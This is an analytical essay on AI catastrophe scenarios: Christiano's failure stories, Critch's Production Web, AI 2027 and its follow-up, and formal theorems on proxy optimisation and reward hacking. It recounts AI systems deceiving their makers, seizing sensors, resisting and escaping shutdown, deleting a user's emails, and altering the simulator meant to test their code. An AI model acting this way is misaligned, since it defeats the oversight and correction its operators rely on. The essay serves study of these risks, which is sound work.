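The last row is an inference from the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because the scales are older than their paper.

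Christiano's 2021 story is hard to place on the pressure scale. People carry on after a series of frauds, which suggests more pressure than in part 1, but they also put a lot of effort into repairs, which suggests less pressure to cut corners. Both can be true if each fault is easy to repair and stopping altogether would be ruinous.

Writers can also use the scales to build new stories. With very high pressure, poor decisions and failed fixes, the small frauds in Christiano's story become large disasters. An AI adviser misleads a government, autonomous weapons attack cities, and each disaster weakens the response to the next until systems with fairly modest abilities can take over. If a takeover requires very little ability, one system might succeed through a single exceptional skill, such as manipulation. In another variant, military systems pursue their own countries' goals but misjudge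 one another and start a war that nobody can stop.

### Detail and probability

Each added detail makes a story less likely, even though vivid details tend to make it feel more likely. Multiplying Christiano's three percentiles for his 2021 story as if they were independent gives between 0.1% and 0.8%, but that is not an estimate of the story's probability, because a percentile marks a position on a scale. If alignment in the story is as hard as at the 10th percentile of his expectations, he gives a 10% chance to worlds where it is at least that hard. Catastrophe may not require a world that extreme. One of his three unusual settings is a society *more* competent than he expects, and a more typical society would presumably fail more easily.

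Dependence between assumptions can also change the result a lot. If the first of three assumptions has a 20% chance of holding, and each later one has a 50% chance given that the earlier ones hold, there is a 5% chance that all three hold. Many variants also share the same core. Twenty mutually exclusive variants with a 0.4% chance each would add up to 8%, even though a reader could fairly call each one far-fetched.

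Some researchers therefore prefer disjunctive scenarios, which list several paths to the same result. For example, people might give an AI system its freedom because it makes money, they trust it, they think it deserves to be free, or they are dying and desperate. Or the system might stay confined and give a company such good advice that nobody dares to ignore it. A critic who rejects one path still has to deal with the others. The list helps much less if all the paths share a doubtful premise, such as that the system will seek power.

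A 2021 survey of AI safety and governance researchers suggests that no single story covers most of the risk. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among possible causes. On average, they gave 18% to part 1 of *What failure looks like*, 16% to part 2, 16% to a superintelligence like the one Bostrom describes, 26% to war and misuse combined, and 25% to other scenarios.

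In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai raised the related worry that a vivid story about one risk can stick in readers' minds and make them think it is the main or only thing to worry about. He offered five alternatives, including AI propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane, and groups of settlers who use AI to build separate utopias that turn out terrible. Christiano answered that he wanted to show what failure looks like when business otherwise continues as usual, so that readers could separate objections to the existence of any risk from objections to a fast takeoff or a war.

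### Where the armies are

The researcher Carl Shulman complained that the wording of Christiano's stories misled readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control in them. He cited a Vox article that described part 1 as a story of human irrelevance and not exactly extinction. He wanted readers to understand that machines end up controlling the means of force, and that people could not take power back even if they united.

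Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the end state, partly because he counted control of the military as a central example of "influence" and most readers would not. But he had two reasons for saying little about armies. He expected machines to win before they were able to beat a united humanity in open war, so a story about that war would make unity look like a solution when it would only give people more time. He also thought developers could probably train systems to avoid killing people by training them to produce results that look acceptable on video. Readers who worried mainly about killer robots might then conclude that the problem was solved.

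Shulman pointed out that Christiano had himself described how a system trained this way could tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that he expected people to solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he thought they would more likely fail narrowly, after preventing at least blatant tampering for a long time. Most plans to corrupt a sensor would pass through stages that a weaker AI could recognise. His 2021 story, in which machines seize the sensors, assumes that alignment is harder than he expects.

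Shulman still doubted that the halfway world of part 1 could last. He thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage, while people who had lost the power to correct things would go on to lose almost everything. Shulman and Christiano disagreed less than it first appeared, because Christiano accepted that a robot takeover would follow part 1, perhaps about a year later.

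### Too much competence, too little resistance

Kendiukhov (2026), in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, argues that most stories make people too competent. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) The writers often seem to want to persuade sceptics, so they ask whether a brilliant machine could beat a reasonably competent civilisation. Kendiukhov wants more stories in which a moderately superhuman AI beats a civilisation that handles new dangers badly.

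As evidence, Kendiukhov describes a bug at OpenAI that reversed the sign of a reward. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible, and the team was asleep until training finished. In another case, an AI agent began deleting the emails of a director of alignment at Meta, who had to run to her computer to stop it. Kendiukhov proposes similar scenarios in which a minister tells a laboratory to turn off its safety filters, a company skips an alignment technique because it adds 2% to costs, and people openly help a hostile AI because they find it exciting or profitable.

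One commenter answered that such a world would also be bad at building AI, and that clumsy systems might fill the internet with scams and broken code, or disrupt chip factories, long before any could kill everyone. Another hoped that a damaging near miss would make organisations more careful. Kendiukhov's examples show that carelessness is common, even among people whose job is safety. But people noticed these mistakes, so the examples are weaker evidence that carelessness would continue after a disaster.

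The criticism barely weakens Christiano's argument, because he deliberately assumed a competent society. It matters more to anyone who uses his story to choose precautions, because a better way of detecting hidden collusion between machines won't help if a minister can order a company to ignore what it finds.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes nearly the opposite complaint about gradual stories, which is that society slides towards catastrophe in them without meaningful opposition. He argues that the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* only reinforces the danger, whereas real societies also push back. People act on what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The mere expectation of very powerful AI could therefore produce a sudden upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity. Automation might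 then stop, reverse, or continue at different speeds in different countries.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance and explain why it might fail, but they say much less in their summary about what a serious attempt would look like, such as an election fought over automation or a general strike while employers still need workers. Jedlička's argument is a good reason to expect more possible futures than the gradual stories describe, though he doesn't show that the extra ones are safer. Resistance can come too late, or demand greater sacrifices than people are willing to make. In one version of the Production Web, some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war.

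## Where a human decision could have changed the outcome

Christiano's 2021 story ends in catastrophe although most people in it act sensibly. He later said that people could have avoided this ending in many ways, none of which the story highlights. They could have learned to build aligned systems, foreseen the outcome and made deals to prevent it, put more far-sighted people in charge of institutions, or set up a competent world government. It helps to compare such options by the stage at which each would have worked and who could have acted.

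### A test for leverage

A step in a story has leverage if changing it, while leaving everything before it the same, would prevent the bad ending. Hiring a second auditor for the factory has little leverage, because it changes what the factory has to fake but the machines still seize the sensors. A training method that reliably produced honest factories would have a lot of leverage.

A step can pass this test and still be useless in practice, because nobody at the time would have taken it. So we also ask whether people could have seen the need for it at the time, who would have had to agree to it, and what they would have had to give up.

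Suppose catastrophe is certain unless people intervene (the numbers here are invented). An early change would prevent it half the time, but people have only a 10% chance of making that change, so it lowers the risk by five percentage points. A late change that people are 90% likely to make, but that works only 2% of the time, lowers the risk by 1.8 points.

### The test applied to Christiano's story

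Christiano lists no interventions, so this table is an interpretation of his story, and its answers are rough judgements.

| Stage | What people could do differently | Would the story still end badly? | Could they see the need? | Who would have to agree? | Cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a training objective | Train systems to be honest about what they are doing | Probably not, if the method works | Some researchers could | One developer at a time, if honesty costs nothing; otherwise all of them | Depends on the method |
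| Starting to judge by results | Use only plans that people can follow | Probably not, if everyone does it | Barely | Rival firms and armies | High, and growing |
| The first frauds | Find out why the systems cheated before giving them more to do | Perhaps not | Yes | Regulators and large developers in the leading countries | Moderate |
| The last chance to shut down | Leave the new factories idle until experts understand them | Yes, if one country stops alone; perhaps not, if all do | Many are frightened but can't name the harm | At least the United States and China | Very high |
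| Alarms lose their meaning | Act on a true warning | Almost certainly | No | Everyone who depends on the machines | Close to collapse |

Christiano said that the developers in the story deploy misaligned systems because these are often useful anyway, and because the developers know of no other method that is similarly useful. Humans could therefore have changed the outcome at this stage mostly through earlier research. If researchers had found an equally useful method that produced aligned systems, a single company could have adopted it without losing anything. If the method had made systems 20% less productive, rivals could have gained by skipping it, and developers would have needed an agreement to use it. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax.

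Success here would also help at every later stage, because people would have warnings they could use. Christiano said that aligned watchdogs would explain to people how the sensors could become corrupted and which policies would prevent it.

The move to judging by results is harder to resist because it doesn't look much like a decision. In his 2023 talk, Christiano pointed out that most people already can't explain what goes on in an Amazon warehouse and trust that somebody had a reason for it. He said this is "not inherently even a bad thing." A manager might read every factory design in full one year and only the summaries the next. If she insisted on understanding everything, her company would lose business to competitors that didn't.

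A narrower rule would require less sacrifice. People could judge factories by their results alone but insist on understanding the machines that report on other machines, such as cameras, audit software and communications networks. In the story, machines build all of these. Under this rule, factories could still produce misleading results, and capable machines could still attack sensors that people had designed, but they would have to do so without help from inside the network.

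The best time to intervene is after the first frauds, when the evidence is public, the losses are survivable, and people still understand what a factory does. People could also establish that the systems had cheated knowingly. In the story, people correct the incentive and carry on. They could instead have treated the frauds as evidence about the training method and asked what else such systems would do if they expected never to be caught.

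That response wouldn't have been enough alone, since people would still have needed a better method. It would have given them time to look for one while slowing down meant fairly little sacrifice. But a reasonable regulator might have seen no reason for it, because human advisers commit fraud too and the repair worked in every case she could check.

By the time many people want to stop, a country that shuts down its machines alone mainly reduces its own influence, because its rivals keep theirs running. A joint shutdown could change more, but only if people use the time to learn how to build something safer. The forecasts people consult at this stage also make continuing look better, because they include the military disadvantage of stopping but not the eventual catastrophe.

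By the time people can't tell true alarms from false ones, it is too late to make the decisions that would have helped. Inspectors who had kept up their own understanding of some part of the economy could at least check warnings about it, but nobody can train such inspectors quickly enough at this stage.

### Decisions that recur across stories

A 2021 comparison of takeover stories lists the "crucial decisions" in each, meaning identifiable human choices without which the takeover wouldn't happen. Every story requires somebody to develop transformative AI, which is AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Four of the five slow stories, including Christiano's and the Production Web, also require people to automate on a large scale and respond inadequately to warnings.

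In the fast stories, people make fewer decisions that could have changed the outcome. With a single superintelligence, they decide only whether to develop it and perhaps whether to release it. In the fast version of the Production Web, somebody also has to share the key software widely. If one group had kept the software to itself, the result might have been a different disaster, with that group in control.

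In several of the stories, people could change the outcome by responding to warnings, but only if AI develops slowly enough for warnings to appear. Preventing the development of transformative AI would avert the catastrophe in all of them. It is also the most demanding choice, because people would have to give up the benefits before seeing much of the harm.

Large-scale automation happens as thousands of firms each replace some of their staff. Nobody gets to vote on the whole, so calling it a decision is a little misleading. The 2021 comparison treats decisions and competitive pressure as overlapping views of the same events, because pressure leads to bad decisions and decisions about regulation can change the pressure.

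A story that requires ten separate mistakes offers ten chances to prevent the ending, but it is less believable because all ten mistakes have to happen. The most believable stories end the same way whatever most individuals choose, so they offer few good places to intervene.

### Alignment or coordination

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who reviewed Christiano's 2021 story alongside the Production Web, thinks both depend on machines not doing what people want and on people failing to coordinate. If people fixed either failure, or made it much less severe, he would no longer find either story very plausible. He guesses that technical researchers choosing what to work on next would do more good on alignment than on coordination, other things being equal. But he thinks a researcher's own interest in a topic matters more, and he later told Critch that their conversations had convinced him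 the ranking wasn't very important.

This is advice about research, not about what a minister or a chief executive should do. Making a failure much less severe is also hard, because if a new method made half the machines honest, the other half might still be able to seize the sensors.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch gives two explanations of how humanity dies out in the Production Web. The first is that many machines and firms each contributed, so the remedy is to give all of them strong preferences against harming humanity. The second is that competition to produce gradually excluded people from control and then from existence, so the remedy is to reduce competition and find more cooperative ways for firms to deal with one another. He calls the two kinds of remedy "complementary, and arguably necessary."

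He doubts that repairing individual systems is enough, because competition works as a control loop, like a thermostat. If somebody opens a window, the heating comes on and the room returns to its old temperature. In the Production Web, if one company slows down to consult its human board, faster companies take its customers and the economy as a whole speeds up again. To change the result, people have to change the rules under which all the companies compete, which economists call mechanism design.

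Critch also thinks that large technology companies will work on alignment anyway, because they want their products to follow instructions. He therefore wants additional researchers to study bargaining and cooperation between AI-run companies, though he doesn't want existing alignment researchers to switch.

Christiano asked where a company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would ever act against their interests. As in Critch's story, such a company would automate completely, trade with other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as possible, but it would use the proceeds for its shareholders. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work hard to secure some for them. Its automated chief executive would also explain to the board where events were heading.

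Critch answered that the board would have told its AI chief executive to consult it less often, because the meetings slowed the company down. The AI might warn that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board would tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but none could arrange it.

He treats alignment as a matter of degree and worries that small shortfalls compound. He pointed out that multiplying 1 by itself a million times gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives a very different answer (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). So if each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of what people cared about, practically nothing would be left. This assumes that the losses multiply and that nobody makes up for any of them. Regular corrections would stop the losses from compounding, but Critch expects boards to give them up.

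Christiano replied that a machine is clearly misaligned if it keeps its owner happy day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants. If it takes someone's property and won't return it when asked, researchers don't need a finer scale of alignment to see the problem.

Christiano also thinks that looking after people costs very little. Suppose most investors save 99% of their income and one saves 95%, spending the rest on a good life. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this investor's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third. Either way, the investor would be thousands of times richer than before.

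Critch worries mainly that countries trying to keep up would copy or invest in their rivals' most ruthless companies, which would then come to dominate everywhere. Christiano asked why ruthless companies would do better than companies that also invested heavily but cared about people. He also doubted that the ruthless ones would help one another, because an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese one would lose ground to a manufacturer that charged for them. The two didn't resolve their disagreement.

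Shulman sided with Christiano. He said that a handful of governments control enough of the world economy to force a slowdown, and that they regulate companies and invade small countries over much less than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, the leaders of these governments would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else. He accepted that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thought this unlikely. Critch gave at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would lose control over AI by competing with each other, until humanity died out.

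Another commenter suggested that military AI systems might be loyal but bad at bargaining. These systems could persuade their leaders in good faith to make threats that led to a war nobody could stop. Shulman answered that leaders would be unlikely to hand over such decisions completely to a system that couldn't foresee the result. His answer depends on leaders judging their systems well during an arms race.

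Christiano makes the stronger argument about the Production Web as Critch wrote it, because Critch never identifies a harmful choice that a well-aligned company would make. But Christiano doesn't explain how companies would become so well aligned while racing one another. A board that cancels meetings to save time might also reject a safer training method that takes longer. And a company that serves its shareholders perfectly may do nothing for people who own no shares.

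Critch says more work is needed to establish what level of competition is tolerable and how people could tell whether a new arrangement was more cooperative. One commenter thought the dispute depended on whether people could keep slightly misaligned systems in check indefinitely through good institutions and constant vigilance. In Christiano's 2021 story, a competent society tries something close to this, but it works only for a while.

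### Why late action fails

*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) examines why people might not take back control after realising that something is wrong. It discusses part 1 of Christiano's 2019 essay, but its answers also fit the later story. Competitive pressure, opposition from people who profit, and ambiguity about whether anything is wrong could all delay action. The delay could become permanent if society comes to depend on the machines or if the machines resist correction.

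People who benefit from a system can oppose restrictions on it without conspiring. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, while regulators were trying to bring in new rules, and that five oil companies had spent €251 million on lobbying in the European Union since 2010. In Christiano's story, the beneficiaries also include ordinary people with beautiful new homes. A politician who wanted to close the factories would have to explain to them what they were giving up and why, when nobody could point to a victim.

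To show how dependence works, Clarke imagines a study finding that electricity will eventually make humanity's future worse. People would probably look for ways to modify the grid, and some would try to refute the study. They almost certainly wouldn't switch the power off, because that would destabilise society and make war more likely. Even if giving up electricity were the right choice, it would be disastrous for the people who made it, and the benefit would come much later.

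People also lose the skills they would need to take over from the machines. If machines do the work of doctors and lawyers, society will probably save money by closing most medical and law schools, and a generation later few people could do that work. Clarke compares this to the spread of farming, which may have made people less healthy but let them raise larger populations. After some generations, farmers couldn't return to hunting and gathering because they had too many people to feed and had lost many of the necessary skills.

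A shutdown would therefore do more harm the longer people debate it, because they keep growing more dependent on AI. They could slow this by continuing to train some doctors and engineers to work without AI. That training would seem most wasteful at the start, which is also when it would be easiest to provide.

The machines have a reason to resist correction because it would lower their scores in the short term. If an AI police service keeps reported safety high, switching it off will make the figure fall. How much the systems resist depends on how general they are. A service that tries only to minimise the day's complaints wouldn't run a propaganda campaign, but it might give better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide its opponents, undermine their leaders or cut the funding for research into better AI.

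Clarke's closest historical comparison is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Each tribe had good reason to trade land for British guns and tools, because rivals devastated the tribes that had no guns. About 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once the British were well established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war, and by 1872 they had a great deal of control over the country's future.

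Shah found this comparison surprisingly apt, and he thinks people's dependence on the machines and the machines' resistance are the main reasons to expect people to lose control permanently. The comparison is weaker in explaining the cause of the conflict, because the British arrived with their own interests, whereas the machines in Christiano's story get theirs from human training. Clarke also says historical precedents are far from decisive and evidence about the speed of AI progress could change the conclusion completely.

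Faster progress would make the danger easier to notice but leave less time to respond. Clarke therefore suggests preparing in advance a clear and reputable body of work that describes what early warning shots would look like and argues that the problems will get worse. In Christiano's story, such work would have been most useful during the first frauds, when regulators needed a reason to treat them as more than ordinary cheating.

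### One vote in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) places the turning point in a single meeting. By September 2027, the newest system at a fictional American company called OpenBrain, Agent-4, is far better than people at AI research, and there is evidence that it is deceiving its makers. The news leaks, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to keep using it. According to Knowt's *AI 2027* study notes, one ending follows from a six-to-four vote to continue. In that ending, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, and humanity dies out.

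By the leverage test, no stage of Christiano's story comes close to the vote at OpenBrain. Two members could have reversed it by changing sides. They had evidence in front of them and didn't need anyone outside the room to agree. Reversing the vote would have reduced OpenBrain's lead over its Chinese rival.

But the vote is only the first of several things that have to go right in the other ending. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025), the United States then pools its computing power and puts outside overseers into OpenBrain. Outside researchers join the alignment effort, and the company switches to designs whose reasoning people can read, which lets them catch misalignment as it appears. The new system turns out to be aligned with the committee, and China's misaligned system is less capable. If the readable designs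 had failed, or if China had been ahead, the same vote might not have saved anyone.

The position of the fork also reflects how Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario. They wrote the catastrophic ending first and then added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. They found the hopeful branch harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. They say the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". The fork shows where they thought events could still turn out well, which is not necessarily the best place to intervene.

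One reader objected that a system as capable as Agent-4 should have been able to influence the committee. One of the writers replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but worse at corporate politics, or that the committee might decide without Agent-4 knowing. He also suggested treating the objection as a reason to doubt the hopeful ending.

A follow-up, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes two assumptions behind the fork. Two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 doesn't accept being shut down. Expecting its makers to find it out, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The US government eventually orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy it is running. By then Agent-4 has allied with the leading Chinese system, and it soon has copies on computers around the world. This version assumes a somewhat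 more competent government and slightly easier alignment than the original, but the shutdown, which looks like the right decision, still comes too late to contain Agent-4.

When a story forks at one decision, readers can easily see who is responsible. They know who decided, what those people knew and what they were afraid of losing. In Christiano's story, it is hard to name anybody who should have acted differently on a particular day. But a fork also draws attention away from the earlier choices that left ten people with that decision, including OpenBrain's choice to use AI to speed up its own research.

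Kokotajlo's team has since described what it thinks should happen instead. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable successors. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade spent on alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued similarly in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a year. The deal would require two rival governments and several companies to act before anyone had caught a system like Agent-4 deceiving its makers.

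## Formal models: when pursuing a proxy turns harmful

In most of these stories, life gets better while machines push up a proxy, and then something that nobody measured collapses. Several groups of researchers have tried to derive this pattern from general assumptions about goals and resources instead of simply asserting it. Their theorems also have implications for when people would have to intervene.

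### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a set of L attributes that people care about, where an increase in any attribute increases people's utility. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. People can't list everything they value, so they give a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L). The robot then changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as it can go.

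If the world eventually settles into a stable state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could still reduce an omitted attribute a little to increase a rewarded one.

That might be harmless if the omitted attributes don't matter much, but the main theorem gives two conditions under which it is harmful. First, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a world that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* is compact.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the robot eventually drives people's utility down to any given level, however low. This is true for every proxy that omits an attribute and every method of optimising it.

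The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. The more people have of something, the less another unit is worth compared with the resources it uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. If the designers reward only two of the four, no matter which two, total utility eventually drops below its starting level.

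### A budget of ten

Suppose a factory has a budget of 10 to spend on visible quality *x* and unmeasured safety *y*. The true value is ln *x* + ln *y*, and the proxy is ln *x*. At first the factory spends 1 on each and leaves 8 unspent.

| *x* | *y* | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

While there is idle money, quality improves at nobody's expense and the proxy is a perfect guide to progress. After that, every further gain in *x* has to come out of *y*. At (9, 1) a little more safety is worth nine times as much as the same amount of quality, but the proxy gives it no weight. Between the second row and the last, the proxy rises by 0.10 and the true value falls by 4.50. (The example fits the theorem if we treat ln *x* and ln *y* as the two attributes, since ln *y* has no lower limit.)

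The collapse follows from the theorem, but the improvement before it depends on the idle money. If the factory had started at (5, 5), the best possible split, with a value of 3.22, rewarding quality would have done harm from the first step. So a boom like the one in Christiano's 2021 story requires the further assumption that early AI mostly puts unused resources to work or does things nobody could do before. That seems reasonable for the first automated factories.

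The right time to intervene in the example is when the idle money runs out, at *x* = 9. Someone who watches only the proxy won't notice this, because ln *x* rises smoothly through that point. They would have to watch the budget or the safety spending.

### Two remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to limit side effects. If the robot has to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility. In the budget example, the factory would stop at (9, 1), which is well short of the best split but much better than the start. People have to impose this restriction before the robot starts work. They also need a way to protect many things they haven't listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept is difficult. Existing approaches try to limit the robot's overall effect on the world.

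The second remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At regular intervals, people check the state of the world and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. Each new proxy should reward whatever matters most at the margin. At (9, 1) that is safety, so they would change the proxy to ln *y*, and the factory would move money from quality back to safety.

The outcome depends on how often people check. If the factory moves one unit between checks, people can stop it after four checks at (5, 5). If it moves 8.9 units, they next see it at (0.1, 9.9), where the product is already worthless, with a value of −0.01. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can therefore guarantee improvement only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how quickly people react.

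They also have to assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it doesn't destroy resources for nothing. Otherwise, it could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once. If people combine the two remedies, by having the robot trade only between the attributes they name and updating the list often enough, the process leads to the best possible state.

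In Christiano's story, people use the second remedy for years, changing the scoring after each fraud. The model explains why this works at first, but it assumes that at each check people see the whole state of the world, including the attributes that the proxy omits. If a safety sensor instead read 1 whatever the factory spent on safety, people at (9.99, 0.01) would calculate a value of 2.30, see steady progress and leave the proxy alone, however often they checked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that their remedy also depends on people keeping the ability to change the score, and the machines in the story eventually stop them from doing so.

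### Floors, caps and subtler errors

The theorem's claim that utility can fall without limit holds only if some attribute can get worse without limit. Suppose a mechanical interlock keeps *y* from falling below 0.5. The worst the factory can then do is (9.5, 0.5), which is worth 1.56. This value is lower than it could have been but still higher than at the start. People end up worse off than they began only if *y* can fall below about 0.10. A hard minimum on an important attribute can therefore prevent a disaster even with a bad proxy, provided people set it early and the machines can't remove it.

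The theorem also assumes that the robot always gains from more of whatever the proxy measures. If people stopped rewarding quality above *x* = 9, the factory would gain nothing by cutting safety to raise quality further. But they would have to choose the cap before they knew how much safety they needed, and a cap of 9.9 would let the value fall to −0.01. Once the factory reached the cap, it would also have no reason to protect safety.

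Neither change removes the problem in general, because a lower limit on value helps only if the outcome at that limit is acceptable to people. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) restricts value to between 0 and 1. In its simplest model, developers deploy a system if its values differ from people's in at most a certain share of all possible states. The paper calls a system's values catastrophic if optimising them hard enough always reduces human value to the lowest level available.

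One example is a railway junction with two switches and therefore four settings. People value the best setting at 0.9 and the one that makes two trains crash at 0. A system that agrees with people about the other three settings but values the crash at 1.0 will choose the crash. That system is wrong about a quarter of the settings, but with ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and a system with one such error would be wrong about less than 0.1% of them. If people regard no state as perfect, only a test that allows no errors can exclude catastrophic values.

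The requirement is looser if people would be fully satisfied with many outcomes. Suppose they consider 9 states out of 100 perfect. A catastrophic set of values then needs at least ten errors, since it has to rate all nine perfect states too low and a terrible one too high. These results show that catastrophic values could pass a test, but not that training is likely to produce them.

Cross and colleagues also respond to Neth, who argued that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model considers too few kinds of proxy. A proxy might depend on every attribute and still be simpler than what people want. Cross and colleagues find a condition under which such proxies can also be catastrophic, so adding the missing measurements isn't always enough to prevent catastrophe.

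Another error is to reward a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in one simple environment, even a slight reward of this kind can cause severe misalignment. As an invented example, suppose a system earns 1 point for each day it holds research funds and 100 points for curing a disease, after which it has nothing to do for 1,000 days. Curing the disease averages about 0.1 points a day, so the system scores higher by keeping the funds.

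### How much people would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a safe objective must contain. They study objectives that depend only on results, and assume that true value lies between −1 and 1. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that lies between the performance of random behaviour and that of a highly capable system pursuing an arbitrary goal.

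Random behaviour is fairly safe by this standard, because the danger comes from competence. A humanoid robot with an untrained network will probably fall over, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might change the world so much that people couldn't recognise it.

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits people must communicate. This minimum is the product of two factors. One grows with the information needed to pick out a single safe outcome, and the other grows with the number of safe outcomes people have to describe in case the first ones prove unattainable. For a coding agent that runs software for a power grid, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and people might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

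That estimate depends on the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value, but they still treat the clusters as unrelated. People's judgements generalise much further. Someone who knows that a blackout in Paris is bad doesn't need to be told that one in Lyon is bad too. The theorem is therefore better evidence that safety could require a very large amount of information than that it actually does.

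The power grid example also shows why fixing the objective might fail. An agent rewarded for fewer outages could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator meant to test its code. Once people identify a trick like this, they can usually change the objective to rule it out, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible tricks to exclude them all in advance.

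They find a middle range in which a poor objective is still useful, and call this Goldilocks' Law. Even if people can communicate very little, some proxy will beat random behaviour as long as the system doesn't optimise it too hard. This suggests limiting a system's capability before deployment. But the theorems cover only objectives that people fix in advance, and don't rule out the regular updates that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, or objectives that evaluate actions directly.

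### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether people could find a proxy that is safe to pursue however a system goes about it. A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

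J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

A proxy is hackable if the system can switch from one policy to another that scores better on the proxy but is worse by the true objective. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Suppose a robot cleans a house with three rooms, and people value each clean room at 1. If they reward it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom gives an unhackable proxy, because the kitchen is worth too little to reverse any ranking.

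This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans only the attic, and only on half the days, chosen at random. Its proxy reward and its true reward are both 0.5. If it instead cleans only the kitchen, every day, its proxy reward is 0 and its true reward is 1, so the worse policy now scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a system can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. To see why, we can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, and treat those frequencies as a point in a many-dimensional space. Each reward function has a direction in this space in which it rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change in behaviour raises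 the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, and a system that can adjust its behaviour freely can make that change.

It doesn't help to consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible, because that set still leaves room for a small step in any direction. A finite list of policies does help. For any such list there is an unhackable proxy that isn't trivial and doesn't simply copy the true ranking. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem slightly, by excluding lists whose policies all lie on one line in the space of behaviour.)

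People could make a proxy safer by narrowing the options before training, for example by limiting a factory to 50 designs that engineers have checked. They would lose the benefits of any better design they had excluded. They would also still have to find a safe proxy, and the construction in the proof requires the true reward, which they usually can't write down.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. It counts a proxy as hackable if some policy scores badly on it but does very well on the true objective, even if the agent is unlikely to learn that policy. A robot learning to wash dishes, for example, is unlikely to learn to solve climate change. A hackable proxy may therefore never lead to hacking in practice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we can't infer from hackability alone whether the resulting behaviour will be harmful. In the budget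 example, ln *x* is hackable even with the interlock, since (9.5, 0.5) scores higher than (9, 1), but people still gain by using it.

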